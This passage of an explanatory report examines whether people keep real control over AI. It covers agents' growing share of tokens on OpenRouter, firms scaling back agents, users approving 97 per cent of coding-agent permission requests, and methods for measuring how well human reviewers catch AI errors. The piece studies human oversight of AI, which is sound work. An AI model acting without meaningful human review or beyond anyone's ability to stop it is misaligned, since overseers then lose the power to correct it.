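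Epoch AI did not ask whether the coworker or contractor could take the task back. A future survey could ask who would do the task if AI became unavailable tomorrow, and how long that person would need to reach the previous standard. If the time needed rose from days to months over several years, that would be much better evidence of lost influence than a rise in delegation alone.

### Agents' share of AI use

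AI agents choose many of their own steps, so a large rise in their activity might suggest that people are directing less of what AI does. In August 2026, agents on the routing service OpenRouter used a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users, according to Tom's Hardware. Agents' use had grown 14-fold since February and human use 2.8-fold. The averages appear to be per day, since Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts the service's total at about 250 trillion tokens a month.

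Cached prompts make up more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens, so fewer than 1.1 trillion were new, which is below the total for human users. That total probably includes some cached text too, so the comparison is uncertain.

Tokens are also a poor measure of how many tasks agents do. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes research that found coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chats about code. If that ratio held across OpenRouter, agents could use five times as many tokens as people while doing only one task for every 190 human chats.

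OpenRouter has to guess which users are agents. It labels each customer key (the code that identifies a customer's software) as agentic, human or mixed, based on signs such as how often the software uses tools and how long it pauses between requests. The mixed group grew 4.7-fold, and the agents' lead could be larger or smaller depending on how much of that group's traffic came from agents.

The data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly instead of through OpenRouter. A year earlier, Google's models alone were reportedly processing several times as many tokens. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* calls the data a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume comes from outside the United States, but that doesn't make up for the missing users. The figures are good evidence that agents' activity is growing fast on one platform, but they don't show who sets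 the agents' goals or whether anyone could stop them.

### Whether people take work back

A KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders found that 49 per cent had scaled back their use of AI agents when running costs exceeded the benefits, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*. This is encouraging evidence that many firms can still reverse their decisions to delegate. But it doesn't show that people resumed the work, since firms might have dropped it or moved it to cheaper software. Running costs could also fall, which would remove this reason for scaling back.

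It is harder to find out whether people who remain formally in charge of AI ever overrule it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is theoretical or uses controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks. One of the few published figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding tool's permission requests. The company suggests that approval can become a habit, and has made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans.

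The 97 per cent approval rate could reflect either careful or careless review. If 3 per cent of requests were bad and users rejected exactly those, their judgement was perfect. If 10 per cent were bad, users approved at least 70 per cent of the bad ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how often people override a machine with how often the machine is wrong.

### How to measure human review

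Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on 10,000 benefit applications a month, and staff review them all. Independent experts recheck a random sample and estimate that 500 of the recommendations are wrong. The staff overturn 200 recommendations, of which 150 were wrong and 50 were right. They have caught 30 per cent of the errors and added 50 of their own, so the number of errors falls from 500 to 400.

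A year later, a better system makes 100 errors a month. The staff overturn 50 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong. The overturn rate has dropped from 2 to 0.5 per cent, but the share of errors that staff catch has risen from 30 to 40 per cent. Someone who saw only the overturn rate might conclude that human control had collapsed, even though it had improved.

The experts' sample should include decisions that staff accepted, decisions they changed and decisions that never reached a person. The last group matters because, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out, oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers get to see. In offices where real errors are rare, managers could insert test cases with known faults. If staff caught 30 out of 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between 21 and 39 per cent. If they caught the same share of 400, the range would narrow to between about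 26 and 34 per cent. Invented faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the tests should copy mistakes the system has made.

Staff may also agree with AI because they saw its answer first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The office could ask staff to decide a random tenth of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation and then let them change their minds. It could then count how often they changed a correct decision to a wrong one.

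Even good judgement gives people no influence if a manager or the software ignores it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls review that only looks like control "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. The office would need to record how long each review took and whether each correction changed the payment. Applicants' appeals offer another check, but a low number of appeals may mean only that people don't know how to appeal or are afraid to. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also checking how accessible the procedure is and how often appeals succeed.

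None of this shows how well staff could do the work without AI. To find out, the office could switch the system off for one day every few months and count how many applications staff decided correctly. If they got 100 right the first time and 60 two years later, with the same number of staff and similar cases, they would be losing the ability to take the work back. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills when agents do the work for them. Regular days without AI would also give staff practice, though applicants would wait longer for a decision.
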